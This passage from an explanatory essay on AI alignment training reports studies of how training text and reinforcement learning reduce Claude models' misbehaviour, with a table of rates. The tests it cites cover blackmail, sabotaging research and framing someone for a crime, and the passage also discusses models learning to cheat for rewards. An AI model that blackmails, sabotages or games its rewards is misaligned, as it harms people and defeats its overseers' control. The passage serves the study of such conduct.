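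The reward model from RLHF also did poorly in the new setting. The researchers tried using its scores to pick good examples of an AI facing a dilemma, but this worked even less well than asking a language model to remove the examples in which the AI misbehaved. They think the scores were a poor guide to what was appropriate there. Going from one block to five in the grid didn't change the caregiver's rule, but moving from conversation to independent action raises questions about right and wrong that ordinary chats rarely do.

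Kutasov and colleagues then compared several kinds of text for training Claude Sonnet 4. The rates below are averages over three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Added training text | Millions of tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists a temptation much like those in the tests | 30 | 15% |
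| The same, with more discussion of its values | about 30 | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

The examples in the second row made little difference, even though they showed the right behaviour every time. Adding reasons helped far more. The advice in the last row worked as well as 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests, even though the AI in the advice examples only talked to someone and never had to act. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate was 19 percent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why).

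A separate automated audit checked for misconduct in a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour, while training on cases like the tests did not improve the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

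The researchers also checked whether the improvement survived later training. They trained some models on documents about Claude's constitution, then put these and a baseline model through reinforcement learning. The models trained on the documents kept their advantage. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. For the learner in the grid, by contrast, every further step of training worked against what the caregiver had taught. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its later rewards encouraged cheating.

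The models also seemed not to have fully taken on the character in the documents. They gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and even Claude Opus 4.5 still did this.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is the team's overall judgment rather than the result of one experiment, but the team has investigated Claude's misconduct in real incidents as well as in tests. It fits the earlier findings, since most of the text about test-like dilemmas also failed to help elsewhere. Good generalisation seems possible, but developers can't assume it will happen.

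### What this means for a trainer with a button

Unlike a button press, the advice and documents contained reasons. Turing wanted a second channel for instructions because rewards carry little information, and the results with Claude support his view. But this way of making good behaviour carry over loses part of the original appeal of human reward, because somebody had to write Claude's constitution.

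Training on text can also change what a learner takes from later rewards. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how they should behave, before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. Similarly, if two care robots start with different ideas about what nurses want, the same rewards might lead one to value patients' relief and the other to value the nurse's approval.

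Reward can produce broad improvements too. In an OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on realistic situations to encourage beneficial traits. The model improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the areas used in training, and kept its gains under adversarial pressure. This supports the proposal more than the results from text alone do, but it doesn't show that a model would go on learning for months after the rewards stopped.

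That second test applies to few chatbots. A chatbot normally runs without its reward model, and its network doesn't change until the developers train it again. Its good behavior lasts for the same reason the frozen learner kept walking to green squares, so it is weak evidence that a learner that keeps learning would keep the motives its trainers gave it.

A trainer could test whether the learned motive lasts before leaving for good. The trainer would stop giving rewards to a care robot for a month and move it to an unfamiliar ward, where it would keep learning from its internal reward under supervision. A copy with learning turned off would work on the same ward for comparison. Nurses who had trained neither robot would then judge both without knowing which was which. If the robot that kept learning did better, it would have learned something the trainer wanted from its internal reward. If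 its internal reward had risen while the nurses' ratings fell, the trainer would need to start giving rewards again.
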